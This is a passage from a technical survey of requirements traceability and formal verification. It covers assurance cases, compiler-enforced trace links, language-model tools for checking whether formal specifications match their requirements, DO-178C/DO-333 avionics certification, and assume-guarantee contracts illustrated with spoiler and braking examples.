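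*Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) extends this to *assurance cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. The links run from a claim through smaller claims to evidence such as a proof or a test result, and Isabelle rechecks the document after each edit. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) automate the production of evidence in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*. Their software turns requirements in controlled English into formal assertions, sends each one to a suitable verification tool and enters the result in the assurance case. These steps can rerun without human help when the robot's software model changes, but if a requirement changes, someone has to rewrite it in the controlled English.

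Assurance cases in the usual graphical notation have a symbol for assumptions. Yan and colleagues introduce the notation with an example in which one such symbol contains the words "All hazards have been identified". The link to this assumption is correct, but an auditor who follows it finds only that sentence, which may be harder to establish than everything else in the diagram.

### Making a broken link stop the build

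People have to maintain all these links, and under deadline they often don't. In *ReqToCode*, Schlathölter (2026) proposes letting the compiler enforce them. A generator reads the project's requirements database and creates a named constant, called a *Traceable*, for each requirement. Developers mention the constant in the code that implements the requirement and in the tests that check it. When someone withdraws a requirement, its constant first becomes deprecated, and developers see warnings wherever they have used it. After a grace period the generator deletes the constant, and any code that still mentions it fails to compile, so developers can't build the program until they deal with the broken link.

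Edits are harder to handle than deletions. In Schlathölter's example, the requirement "Validate sensor range on input" changes to cover the unit as well as the range. Its identifier stays the same, so the code still compiles. The tool therefore compares dates. The requirement changed on 18 February and the code last changed on 29 January, so the tool warns that the code may be out of date. It also warns when the code is newer than the requirement. But one of the two dates is nearly always later, so almost every link would have a warning, and correcting a typo in the code would replace one warning with the other. ProR's icon is more informative because it stays until a user removes it.

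Schlathölter concedes that a developer can mention a Traceable in code that does nothing to implement the requirement, and that the tool can't detect when a mention is missing. The mechanism would work for formal clauses in any language that rejects undefined names, but with the same limits. For example, a constant for S-1 would compile even when placed next to the faulty F-1.

VNVSpec, the source of the medical-image example, stores each link as a typed object with a relation such as "derives from" or "verifies". It rejects links that would form a circle, so no requirement can be used to justify itself. A scanner creates links to tests by searching the code for requirement identifiers. Evidence can be *pass*, *fail* or *inconclusive*. A requirement that should have a test but doesn't gets an inconclusive record, so the gap appears in the report.

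Arief and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in VNVSpec. It doesn't detect suspect links, although two older open-source tools, Doorstop and OpenFastTrace, do. Evidence never expires, so an old hardware test counts as much as a new one. The ready-made adapters for neural networks record a pass without evaluating the acceptance criteria unless the project supplies its own logic, so an auditor would need to check how each pass was produced.

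Checks on the wording of requirements have similar limits. Arief and colleagues planted four kinds of defect in each of 36 requirements. Their checker caught all 36 cases where they removed the acceptance criteria, but none of the 36 where they added a second obligation with another "shall". It caught 17 of the 36 with the vague phrase "fast and user-friendly", but only because the word "and" triggered a different rule.

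### Do the two ends mean the same?

Tools can check for missing links, sources that no longer exist, edits since the last review, circular chains and undeclared terms without understanding the text. Human readers have had to judge whether a clause means the same as the sentence it is linked to, and mismatches are common enough to justify the effort. Amster and colleagues cite a benchmark for verified programs as an example. When its creators read through the specifications themselves, they judged roughly one in ten to be too weak, and another one in six to be a poor translation of the task. Two projects from 2026 use language models for some of this reading.

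*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses trace links while a model writes the specification. The model first splits a description into *atomic requirements*, each about a single property. For each requirement, it writes tests, which include correct results that the specification should accept and wrong inputs and outputs that it should reject. A map records which requirements each test belongs to. The model then writes a specification in Lean, and Lean tries to prove that the specification handles every test correctly. If Lean's result is inconclusive for a test, a language model judges that test. When a test fails, the map shows which requirement it concerns, and the model repairs the corresponding clause.

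One example task is to find the most frequent element in a list. In [1, 2], both elements occur once and a tie-breaking rule makes 2 the wrong answer, but the first specification accepts it. The failed test is traced to the tie-breaking rule, and the model rewrites only the clause for that rule. Once all the tests pass, the model writes new ones to look for errors in the specification.

On VERINA, a benchmark that scores specifications with tests hidden from the system, this raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 59.0% to 86.6%, and that of Qwen3-Coder-30B, a smaller open model, from 29.3% to 50.3%. Ye and colleagues also tried a version that kept the tests and repairs but didn't split the requirements into atomic ones or trace failures back to them. Opus reached 73.8% with this version, while Qwen reached 20.9%, which is lower than its score without repairs. This is decent evidence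 that a model repairs a specification better when it knows which requirement failed. But because the version leaves out both the splitting and the tracing, it doesn't show how much the links contributed on their own.

The main weakness is that a program written by a language model supplies the expected output for each test. If the model misreads the description, the expected outputs will contain the same error and the tests won't catch it. The benchmark's hidden tests can reveal the error, but a real project has no hidden tests.

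Amster and colleagues built *claimcheck*, which checks a finished clause against the requirement sentence it formalizes. One model translates the clause into plain English without access to the requirement. A second model compares that translation with the requirement and judges whether they express the same guarantee. The steps are separate because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to interpret whatever formula comes next as sorting.

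Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement in four languages. Many benchmarks of this kind contain correct pairs and damaged copies of them, so a judge can do well just by spotting signs of editing. To prevent this, about a third of the pairs are rewrites that change the form of the statement but keep its meaning, so the right answer is "faithful". The score is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs that the judge accepts and the percentage of unfaithful pairs that it rejects, so guessing would score about 50.

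| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Hiding the requirement from the translating model seems to help the judge catch unfaithful pairs. The share it caught was 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points lower when the translating model was given the requirement.

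The result is less impressive for an auditor than it looks in the table, because most of claimcheck's gain over the better-informed single model comes from fewer false alarms. Claimcheck caught slightly more of the unfaithful pairs in Dafny (94.5% versus 92.3%) but fewer in Lean (88.4% versus 95.9%). At the Dafny rates, if 100 of 1,000 clauses were wrong, it would catch about 94 of them and also dispute about 75 of the 900 correct ones. A person could read these roughly 170 disputed clauses in a few days, but the five or six wrong clauses that passed would be hard to find because nothing distinguishes them from the correct ones that passed.

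The advantage also shrinks as models improve. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a variant of claimcheck that also shows the judge the formal statement scored within a point of the single model with the list. Amster and colleagues mention an earlier comparison, on Lean statements written by models, in which translating back did clearly worse than direct judging. They also note that many of the planted errors in Isabelle and Rocq just negate the statement, which is easy to spot, and that every item is short enough to read at a glance. The method is probably worth using as a quick first check, but its error rates on long specifications with unplanted mistakes are unknown.

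### What a correct link leaves unchecked

Suppose the pump's engineer repairs everything, so that *v* and *n* cover any sixty-minute period and a new sentence, "No drug flows while the motor stands still", has its own clause. Every sentence and clause now has a link, and a careful reader agrees that each linked sentence and clause mean the same thing.

The new sentence is still false when someone takes out the cartridge with the tube attached. Translating its clause back into English would not reveal the error, because the sentence and the clause make the same false statement and would match perfectly. Using *D* also assumes, without saying so, that the nurse types the prescribed dose. The glossary defines *D* as that dose, but in the running pump it is whatever number the nurse typed. If the nurse types 50 when the prescription is for 5.0, the pump still satisfies every clause.

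Hallerstede and colleagues' approach can ensure that the specification realises every recorded requirement, but they write that it "cannot identify missing requirements or assumptions". For example, the table has no row for a second pump that gives the same patient another full dose.

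## What must be traced when proof replaces testing in aircraft software?

Aircraft developers must show a regulator how their code traces back to its requirements, and since 2011 they have had detailed rules for replacing tests with proofs. The main document is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, from the American aviation standards body RTCA, and its supplement DO-333 covers formal methods. Testing is expensive enough to make proof attractive. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work.

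### From system requirement to object code

DO-178C starts from the system requirements that system engineers allocate to software. The software team turns these into *high-level requirements*, which state what the software must do, and then into *low-level requirements*, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the source code without further information. A compiler translates the source code into *object code*, the instructions that the aircraft's computer runs. A simplified, imaginary controller for ground spoilers, the wing panels from the Warsaw accident, might have this chain:

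| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Extend the ground spoilers if and only if both main shock absorbers are compressed. |
| High-level requirement | The software shall command "extend" when both shock-absorber signals read "compressed", and "retract" otherwise. |
| Low-level requirement | The function *spoiler_command* returns 1 if *left* = 1 and *right* = 1, and returns 0 otherwise. |
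| Source code | return left && right; |

Developers keep *trace data*, which links neighbouring levels in both directions and links requirements to their tests and test results. Cofer (2012), in *DO-178C*, summarises the aim as showing that software implements its requirements "and nothing else".

How much of this a project must do depends on the worst effect that a software error could have:

| Software level | Worst effect | Objectives | Links between levels | Code that tests must exercise |
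|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | all, plus extra checks on object code that does not trace to source code | each condition, shown to affect its decision on its own |
| B | serious injuries | 69 | all | each decision, with both outcomes |
| C | large loss of safety margin | 62 | all | each statement |
| D | minor | 26 | system to high-level requirements | no set amount |
| E | none | 0 | none | none |

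At Levels A and B, someone other than the author must also carry out more of the checks. DO-178C barely explains why these objectives are enough for each level. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) had to reconstruct the argument, and they observed that the reasoning behind its steps was hard to find.

### Requirements without a parent

A *derived requirement* is one that developers add and that either doesn't trace directly to a higher-level requirement or goes beyond what the higher-level requirements specify. In the spoiler controller, electrical noise might make the switches on the shock absorbers flicker, so a programmer adds a low-level requirement to read each switch every 10 milliseconds and change *left* or *right* only after 20 identical readings in a row.

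This is sensible engineering, but it introduces two assumptions about landings. One is that a delay of a fifth of a second does no harm, although at 150 knots the aircraft covers about 15 metres in that time. The other is that the shock absorbers stay compressed long enough to produce 20 identical readings. In a bouncy landing they may compress and extend several times, and each change restarts the count. The programmer was thinking about electrical noise and may not have realised that the filter relies on assumptions about landings.

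DO-178C therefore requires developers to give a reason for each derived requirement and to send these requirements to the system engineers, including those who assess safety. Proof can't replace this review. Brown, Delseny and colleagues were helping to draft the supplement when they described its 2010 version in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*. They write that formal methods cannot show that a derived requirement is correctly defined or has a reason to exist.

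The safeguard works only if someone recognises that the requirement is derived. If the programmer linked the filter to the high-level requirement about shock-absorber signals, it would look like ordinary detail. An auditor searching for requirements without a parent would miss it, and the safety engineers might never see it.

*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) shows how derived requirements arise. The team developed Level B software that steers a drone away from other aircraft, and modelled its requirements in Alloy, which searches small cases for a counterexample to a claim. Alloy found a case where the drone detected a threat but didn't start a manoeuvre. One requirement didn't specify when manoeuvres should start, and another didn't specify which should come first when there were several threats. The team rewrote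 both and added two derived requirements with a rationale.

The team's traceability matrix also links these derived requirements to system requirements. DO-178C allows this, but an auditor then has to find derived requirements by their label, because a missing link no longer identifies them. The repeated search found no counterexample with up to five objects of each kind. Alloy's output was "Assertion may be valid", which is weaker than a proof for any number of aircraft.

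### What a proof has to come with

The previous edition, DO-178B (1992), mentioned formal methods only as a possible alternative, and applicants had to persuade the authorities case by case. DO-333 requires applicants to show that the method has a precise mathematical definition and is *sound*, meaning that it never reports a property as true when the property might be false. Cofer justifies the soundness of a model checker by citing published work on its algorithms. But a sound algorithm can still have a faulty implementation, so the tool itself may need qualification, which is an approval process. Wagner and Cofer investigated whether a tool could instead produce a certificate for each proof, which a separate program would check. Applicants would then need to qualify only the checking program.

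The formal model must also be a *conservative representation* of the real item, so that whatever is true of the model is true of the item. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) gives the example of a system that turns electrical power on and off in response to inputs *x*, *y* and *z*. One attempt at a simpler model without *y* implies that after *z* the power stays off until the next *x*. This is false of the real system, presumably because *y* can also turn the power on. A conservative model could let the power come on at any time, which allows for *y* without mentioning it. Engineers could still use that model to prove that power stays on from *x* until the next *z*, which is true of the real system.

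The same rule applies when someone translates an English requirement into a formal clause. The clause may demand more than the sentence but never less, as Hallerstede and colleagues proposed for links to requirements in Event-B. DO-333 leaves this check to review or analysis. Brown and colleagues warn that the check may be difficult if the clause is too far from the sentence, and Joyce says it isn't entirely clear what would count as an acceptable demonstration.

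Applicants must also describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis, such as those about the target computer or the range of the data. The proof of the spoiler function depends on the assumption that *left* and *right* are always 0 or 1. In C, *left && right* gives 1 whenever neither value is zero, so if *left* were 2 and *right* were 1, the function would return 1 where the low-level requirement specifies 0. The justification might be a link to the code that reads the switches, if that code can only write 0 or 1. The assumption does not rule out a faulty switch, because a switch stuck at 1 still satisfies it.

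Tests also depend on some assumptions, although Moy and Ledinot say that only formal results do. A test on the real computer includes the processor's actual behaviour, whether or not anyone has described it, but the tester still chooses the inputs and relies on them to resemble what happens in flight. DO-333 at least requires the person doing a proof to write such assumptions down.

### Replacing the checks on test coverage

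Test coverage analysis measures how thoroughly software has been tested, and it is also one of the few routine checks that can point to a missing requirement, much as the orphaned speed limit did in the warehouse cart's software. Developers write tests from the requirements and then look for code that no test has run. Brown and colleagues list the possible explanations for such code: a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code is dead (it can never run) or deactivated.

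A proof covers every case of the requirement it proves, so asking how much of the code it "ran" makes no sense. DO-333 replaces the coverage check with four others:

- *Cover*: the analysis must fully verify each requirement, and someone must check every assumption it uses.
- *Complete*: the requirements must specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
- *Dataflow*: the code must contain no unintended dependence of an output on an input. If *spoiler_command* also read the position of the flaps, this check would reveal it.
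- *Extraneous*: reviewers must look for code that corresponds to no requirement, including code that can never run.

For the last check, DO-333 specifies review or non-formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot explain that no practical formal tool can find all unreachable code without raising too many false alarms to be useful.

The second check finds input cases that a requirement leaves out, which is narrower than finding missing requirements. If the first draft of the spoiler requirement gave 1 when both shock absorbers are compressed and 0 when neither is, a tool could report that it omits the case where only one is compressed. The aircraft at Warsaw was in that state for its first nine seconds on the runway. The engineer then has to choose an output for that case. Choosing may well prompt someone to consider crosswinds, which is a real benefit, but either output would make the specification complete.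 The finished requirement in the table gives 0 and passes the check.

Level A testing would have the same result. To show that each condition affects the decision on its own, a tester needs three cases: both shock absorbers compressed, only the left and only the right. The tester therefore runs the software with only one compressed, expects 0 as the requirement specifies, gets 0 and records a pass. More generally, Moy and Ledinot state that formal methods can't detect all missing requirements.

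Joyce reports that the drafters thought it practical to establish coverage for a component by proof or by testing, but not by a combination of the two. A team that proves most of a component and tests the rest may end up doing nearly all the conventional testing anyway.

### Proofs on real aircraft software

NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012 to show what acceptable evidence might look like. According to NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, the resulting report applies three techniques to a dual-channel flight guidance system, with one case study for each. The techniques are theorem proving, which deduces a property step by step; model checking, which explores every state that a model can reach; and abstract interpretation, which calculates bounds on what a program can do without running it. The report concentrates on evidence for DO-178C's verification objectives and is not a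 complete certification effort. Industrial projects have used the same techniques on different links in the chain:

| Technique | Project | What the engineers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | Airbus unit proof | source code against low-level requirements |
| Model checking | Rockwell Collins cockpit display | low-level against high-level requirements |
| Abstract interpretation, with some theorem proving | Dassault flight controls | source code for run-time errors and values out of range |

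Airbus first used unit proof in 2002, on the A380, and later extended it to the A400M and A350. Engineers write each low-level requirement as a contract for a C function, with a *precondition* on its inputs and a *postcondition* on its outputs. After a programmer writes the function, a tool works out the data and control flows in the code, and an engineer checks these against the design. The tool then tries to prove the postcondition. These proofs replaced some of the unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less effort overall, mainly because engineers can rerun the proofs when the software changes.

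All four replacement checks at Airbus still involve people. Someone verifies each assumption. The tool confirms that a contract covers all possible inputs, but an engineer reads the contract to check that it gives the right kind of value for every output. Another reviewer looks for unreachable code. The high-level requirements are still written in ordinary language, so the proofs do not show whether the low-level requirements capture them.

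Rockwell Collins worked on that higher link for the software that manages the windows on a cockpit display. Its engineers wrote the high-level requirements in English and translated them into temporal logic. The low-level requirements were graphical models, which a model checker compared with the formulas. The work covered 563 properties across five parts of the software and found 98 errors. The engineers stored each English requirement beside its formulas in a requirements database, and independent reviewers checked that the two agreed. This resembles the link table for the infusion pump, with a second person responsible for each *encodes* link.

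Cofer used the project to illustrate how such evidence could meet DO-333. The entry for requirements describes the database and the reviews. The entire entry for assumptions is "All assumptions necessary for the analysis are justified." An auditor would need the assumptions themselves and the evidence for each. A presentation has to be brief, but the difference in detail suggests that developers had a better-established way to record requirements than assumptions.

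Dassault has experimented since 2004 with proofs about flight-control software for its Falcon jets. The software is safe to run only if certain values, such as the numbers it passes to a mathematical library, stay within range. Engineers used to justify a few hundred such conditions by hand. Abstract interpretation now proves about 85% of them and theorem proving the rest. The engineers also widened the ranges of the external inputs to include abnormal values, so the proof depends on fewer assumptions about the aircraft's sensors. Setting this up takes one person about a month and saves about a month on each later release. A manual review still has to confirm that the list of conditions is complete.

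Airbus and Dassault both began this work before DO-333 existed, and uptake of the supplement was slow. Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, wrote that no certification project had yet acknowledged using it, five years after it was adopted. Moy attributed this to a lack of agreement on how to apply it. Moy's employer, AdaCore, sells proof tools for this market and had no obvious reason to understate their use.

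### From source code to the aircraft's computer

A proof about source code is evidence about the aircraft only if the compiler preserves what the engineer proved. DO-333 therefore adds an objective for *property preservation* between source and object code. Airbus meets it by analysing the object code its compiler generates, including the effects of compiler settings.

Moy proposes an indirect check of the compiler's output for SPARK, a programming language with built-in contracts. Developers compile the contracts into the program as run-time checks and run their integration tests, which exercise many functions together. If the compiler had distorted the code, an already proved contract would very probably fail. The developers then rerun the tests without the contracts and compare the outputs, to confirm that the run-time checks didn't change the program's behaviour. These tests give good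 reason for confidence, but they cover only a sample of possible runs, so the argument for the executable is no longer purely a proof.

Tests on the target hardware remain mandatory no matter how much a team proves. Brown and colleagues expect them to stay the primary means of verifying object code, although formal analysis can replace them for some properties, such as a program's maximum running time or the most memory its function calls can use. At Airbus, integration tests cover the informal high-level requirements, timing and the behaviour of the hardware. These tests can reveal a false assumption about the computer because they run on it, but they can reveal a false assumption about runways only if someone thinks to simulate a landing in which it fails.

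### Where the software links stop

The links up from *spoiler_command* end at the system requirement to extend the spoilers if and only if both shock absorbers are compressed. The aircraft requirement above it is that the spoilers must extend once the aircraft has landed, and never in flight. The step between the two requirements depends on the assumption that an aircraft has landed exactly when both shock absorbers are compressed. Someone else makes that assumption before the software team receives its requirement, and none of the team's proofs, tests or links refer to it.

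The standard is designed to rely on requirements set outside it. Joyce describes DO-178B as covering verification but not validation, with the safety requirements as an input. Holloway and Graydon observe that DO-178C places "foundational reliance" on a separate safety process and on the system requirements. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that nobody had attributed a death to faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. The two deaths at Warsaw in 1993 are consistent with that record because the braking software did what its requirements specified. The software involved in the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 also did what its requirements specified.

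The engineers who carry out the system process are responsible for the assumption. ARP4754B, an edition published in 2023 by the engineering standards body SAE International, describes this process. Engineers begin with the whole aircraft's functions, work out how each could fail and how serious the effects would be, and set the assurance levels accordingly. They then divide the requirements among the aircraft's systems, and within each system between hardware and software. During this work they also validate the requirements, which means showing that they are correct and complete enough for the aircraft to be safe.

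Engineers also have to validate assumptions. These may concern how quickly a crew reacts, what weather the aircraft meets, how mechanics maintain it or how another system behaves. Engineers should state each assumption explicitly, tell the people whose work depends on it and support it with evidence from analysis, simulation, tests, experience with similar aircraft or reviewers' judgement. If a wrong assumption would be dangerous, they can also design the system to limit the harm. The emergency override that the Warsaw commission asked Airbus to study would have been such a measure.

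System engineers send software developers the requirements, the software level and any safety constraints, and the developers send back derived requirements and problem reports. Zrelli and colleagues reported such problems to the system engineers after modelling the system requirements in Alloy, which exposed several inconsistencies, including incorrect assumptions about the range at which the drone detects traffic. Alloy could expose this error because the written statements conflicted. It has no access to a real sensor, so it would have missed a wrong range that was consistent across all the statements.

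Neither DO-178C nor NASA's SWE-052 requires trace data to include links to assumptions, and this is the weak point for an auditor. DO-333 has the software team describe and justify the assumptions behind its proofs, and ARP4754B has the system team validate its own, but the two records may be in different documents and perhaps in different companies. An auditor who doubts that *left* is always 0 or 1 can ask the software team. To question whether a landed aircraft compresses both shock absorbers, the auditor has to notice that the system requirement depends on this and then search the system team's validation records. A link from the system requirement to that assumption, and from there to the landing tests behind it, would take a minute to record and would show whether any of the tests included a landing on one wheel.

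Machine learning disrupts the chain at a lower point. Under DO-178C, programmers write code from low-level requirements, but the numbers inside a neural network come from training on data, and no single number can be traced to a requirement. A joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE began work in 2019 on a separate process standard for products that use machine learning, ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe). In guidance issued in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which the component is meant to work, and to show that their data represent it. For a camera system that recognises runways, the domain would include ranges of light and weather, which an auditor could compare with the training images.

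## How do assume-guarantee contracts pass assumptions between components?

In the spoiler example, one team assumes that a landed aircraft compresses both shock absorbers, and another team, perhaps in another company, writes software that depends on this. A *contract* makes such an assumption part of the interface between them. It pairs what a component assumes about its surroundings with what the component guarantees in return. Some of these assumptions are about the world and others are about neighbouring components. If an assumption about a neighbour follows from what that neighbour guarantees, the guarantee *discharges* it. The remaining assumptions are the ones the whole system makes about the world.

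The method comes from the study of concurrent programs. In 1981 Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published a rule for proving facts about a network of communicating programs from each program's assumption and guarantee. Cliff Jones's *rely-guarantee* method (1983) applied the idea to programs that share memory. Each program relies on the others to change shared variables only in certain ways, and guarantees limits on its own changes. In *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), Abadi and Lamport proved a general theorem for combining such specifications.

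Engineers later extended the idea to machines with physical parts. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) uses pairs of assumptions and guarantees to describe computers built into larger machines. In *Contracts for System Design* (2018), Benveniste, Damm and colleagues combined the different versions into one mathematical theory. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) puts the core of that theory into a form that a computer can check.

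### Refinement and composition

A *behaviour* is one complete history of the values of a system's variables. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, treat a component as the set of behaviours it can produce. The assumptions *A* and guarantees *G* of a contract are also sets of behaviours, namely those in which the statements are true. A component *M* implements the contract (*A*, *G*) if each of its behaviours that satisfies the assumptions also satisfies the guarantees:

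*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*

When the assumptions fail, the component may do anything. *Saturation* makes this explicit by replacing the guarantee *G* with *G* ∪ ¬*A*, where ¬*A* is the set of behaviours outside the assumptions *A*. This does not change which components implement the contract, but it makes the formulas shorter. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the formulas for saturated contracts.

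A contract (*A*′, *G*′) *refines* (*A*, *G*) if *A*′ ⊇ *A* and *G*′ ⊆ *G*, meaning that it assumes no more and guarantees no less. An engineer can then replace a component that implements (*A*, *G*) with one that implements (*A*′, *G*′) without rechecking the rest of the system.

The *composition* of two contracts describes the system that their components form together:

*G* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂

*A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂)

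Both guarantees must hold. The composed assumption is the weakest one under which both components' assumptions hold as long as both keep their guarantees. The part after the ∪ covers behaviours in which a component has broken its contract, because the environment can't be expected to prevent them. Two contracts are *compatible* if some environment satisfies the composed assumption.

### A sensor and a brake

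Suppose a car has a distance sensor from one supplier and a brake controller from another. *V* is the visibility, *e* is the size of the sensor's error, and *s* is the gap between the car and an obstacle once the car has stopped, all in metres.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | *V* ≥ 100 | *e* ≤ 2 |
| Brake controller | *e* ≤ 3 | *s* ≥ 5 |
| Both together | *V* ≥ 100 | *s* ≥ 5 |

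The last row follows from the other two. If visibility is at least 100 metres, the sensor's error is at most 2 metres. That is within the 3 metres the controller tolerates, so the sensor's guarantee discharges the controller's assumption and the car stops at least 5 metres short. The last row omits the error because it is internal to the system, but keeps the visibility assumption because neither component guarantees it.

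A sensor with an error of up to 4 metres would make the contracts incompatible, because no amount of visibility would keep the error within 3 metres. A sensor accurate to 1 metre but needing 150 metres of visibility would satisfy the controller, but it would not refine the old sensor's contract, and the system's assumption would become *V* ≥ 150. An auditor comparing the old and new system contracts would see the change without opening the sensor's data sheet.

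The car travels at 20 metres per second, and on a dry road its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. The controller's engineers add 5 metres for the gap and 3 for the sensor's error, and make the controller brake when the sensor reads 33 metres. The true distance is then at least 31 metres, so the car stops at least 6 metres short of the obstacle. If a wet road reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and it hits an obstacle 31 metres away at about 12 metres per second.

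Visibility was good and the sensor was accurate, so both assumptions held. Neither contract has a variable for road friction, and no check on the contracts reports a problem. Strictly, the error is in the claim that the controller implements its contract, since on a wet road the assumption holds and the guarantee doesn't. But composition takes that claim as given, and the controller's supplier has to prove it separately. If the supplier's model of the brakes treats the 8 as a constant, that proof will succeed too.

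Suppose instead that the supplier had written "the brakes can slow the car by at least 8 metres per second squared" among the controller's assumptions. No other component guarantees this, so it would have appeared in the system's contract beside the visibility assumption, where the carmaker's auditor could have asked about rain. The main benefit for an auditor is that every stated assumption is either discharged by a named guarantee or still visible in the system's contract, however many companies lie between. The aviation rules on trace data don't provide this. However, someone still has to state each assumption, and the algebra doesn't help with that.

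A discharged assumption no longer appears in the top-level contract, but the car now depends on the sensor's promise of 2 metres, so an auditor has to look for the evidence behind that promise. The two suppliers must also mean the same thing by "error". If the sensor's supplier means the error of 95% of readings and the controller's supplier means the error of every reading, the tool still reports a match because the numbers fit. The designations described earlier would expose the difference if both suppliers wrote them.

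### When two components rely on each other

Suppose the sensor is accurate only while the car travels at 30 metres per second or less, and the controller keeps the car below that speed only while the sensor is accurate. Each component's guarantee discharges the other's assumption, so the reasoning looks circular.

Abadi and Lamport use two tiny programs to show when circular reasoning between contracts is sound. Each program has one output, which starts at 0, and repeatedly copies the other's output to its own. Each guarantees that its output is always 0 if the other's is, and the conclusion that both outputs are always 0 is correct. Each also guarantees that its output eventually becomes 1 if the other's does, but the conclusion that both outputs eventually become 1 is false, because both stay at 0.

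The two cases differ because "always 0" can only be broken at a definite moment. One of the programs would have to break it first, while the other still satisfied it, and the first program's contract forbids that. Logicians call such a statement a *safety property*, even when no danger is involved. "Eventually 1" has no moment of violation, so neither program is ever the first to break it.

Abadi and Lamport therefore require each guarantee to hold one step longer than its assumption. If the assumption holds through step *n*, the guarantee must hold through step *n* + 1. Both guarantees then hold at step 1, before either component has relied on anything. If both guarantees hold through step *n*, the assumptions they discharge do too, so the guarantees also hold through step *n* + 1. The circular argument about the car works if it meets this condition, for example because the sensor starts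 out accurate and the car starts out slow.

An auditor should therefore be suspicious of a loop of "eventually" promises, even if a table shows a guarantee next to every assumption. But a tool may also reject a loop that is harmless. Maier proved in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that any compositional circular rule that never accepts a false conclusion must fail to prove some true ones.

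### AGREE and a flight control system

The *AGREE* tool attaches contracts to the components in a model of a system's architecture. It uses a model checker to prove that each component's assumptions hold and that the components' guarantees together imply the system's guarantees. To handle loops, it orders the components. A component may rely on any guarantee from earlier steps, but in the current step only on those of components that come before it in the order.

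Dividing a proof in this way can save a lot of time. In a study of an infusion pump, Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016) reports that checking the whole model at once took more than an hour and proved 12 of 19 properties. Analyzing it by component took four and a half minutes.

Backes, Cofer and colleagues (2015), in *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System*, applied AGREE to a control system that NASA designed for a simulated transport aircraft. Four computers check one another and send signals to the same actuators, which move the control surfaces. The team used existing English requirements to write 32 guarantees for five kinds of component. On a laptop, AGREE proved the whole system's contract in 7 seconds and a single computer's contract in under two minutes.

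The work exposed several errors in the requirements:

- A rule for combining four sensor readings covered a spread below the tolerance and a spread above it, but not one exactly equal to it. The team noticed this while writing the formula.
- One requirement set an actuator's gain (the factor that multiplies its command) to 0 if the command had failed, and another set the gain to 1 if a data link had failed. Both failures can happen at once. The authors of the requirements and the engineers who formalised them had all missed this, but AGREE found it by checking whether any component could satisfy the contract for every allowed input.
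- When two redundant signals disagreed, the design sometimes averaged one of them with a third source, although the requirement was to use the third source alone. The domain experts decided that the design was right and changed the requirement.

Backes and colleagues report that they often ended up changing the requirement to fit the design. This may be reasonable, but an auditor would want a record of each change and the reason for it.

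All three errors are conflicts or gaps among written statements, and none is a false assumption about the aircraft or the air around it. The contracts leave out one assumption about the system, which is that all components run on the same clock. This is built into AGREE's language, so it never appears among the top-level assumptions. The designers thought it reasonable for this system, but Backes and colleagues note that many systems have components on different clocks.

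Some of the formulas also differ from the English requirements. One requirement is that the aircraft must remain easy enough to fly after any two simultaneous failures, as judged by pilots on a rating scale. The team could not formalise a pilot's opinion, so it proved instead that the average signal to each actuator stays within bounds. It considered this necessary for good handling, but it is clearly not sufficient. A second substitute requirement is that the number of computers with a *failed* output component only goes down. The formula beside it requires that the number of *valid* signals only goes down, which is nearly the opposite. The formula is probably what the team intended, since failures don't repair themselves, but AGREE could not have detected the mismatch.

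### Letting the tool find the top-level assumption

With AGREE, an engineer writes the system's contract and the tool checks it. *Pacti* instead computes the system's contract from the components' contracts, using only the variables visible from outside. In an example from Incer and colleagues, one component accepts inputs of up to 2 and never outputs more than it receives, and the next component accepts inputs of up to 1. Pacti computes that the pair accepts inputs of up to 1. It does not compose two components if each one's assumptions depend on the other's outputs, so it would reject the loop between sensor accuracy and speed.

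Rouquette, Pinto and Incer (2024), in *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, used Pacti to plan a small spacecraft's visit to an asteroid. They gave each task, such as sending data to Earth or charging the battery, its own contract. Each task assumed only that the battery's charge was not negative at the start. For a sequence of five tasks, Pacti derived the stronger assumption that the initial charge must cover the most that the first task could use. Nobody had written this down, but it followed from the first task's guarantee that the charge would still be between 0 and 100% at the end. Contracts can therefore reveal some unstated assumptions, but only those that follow from stated constraints.

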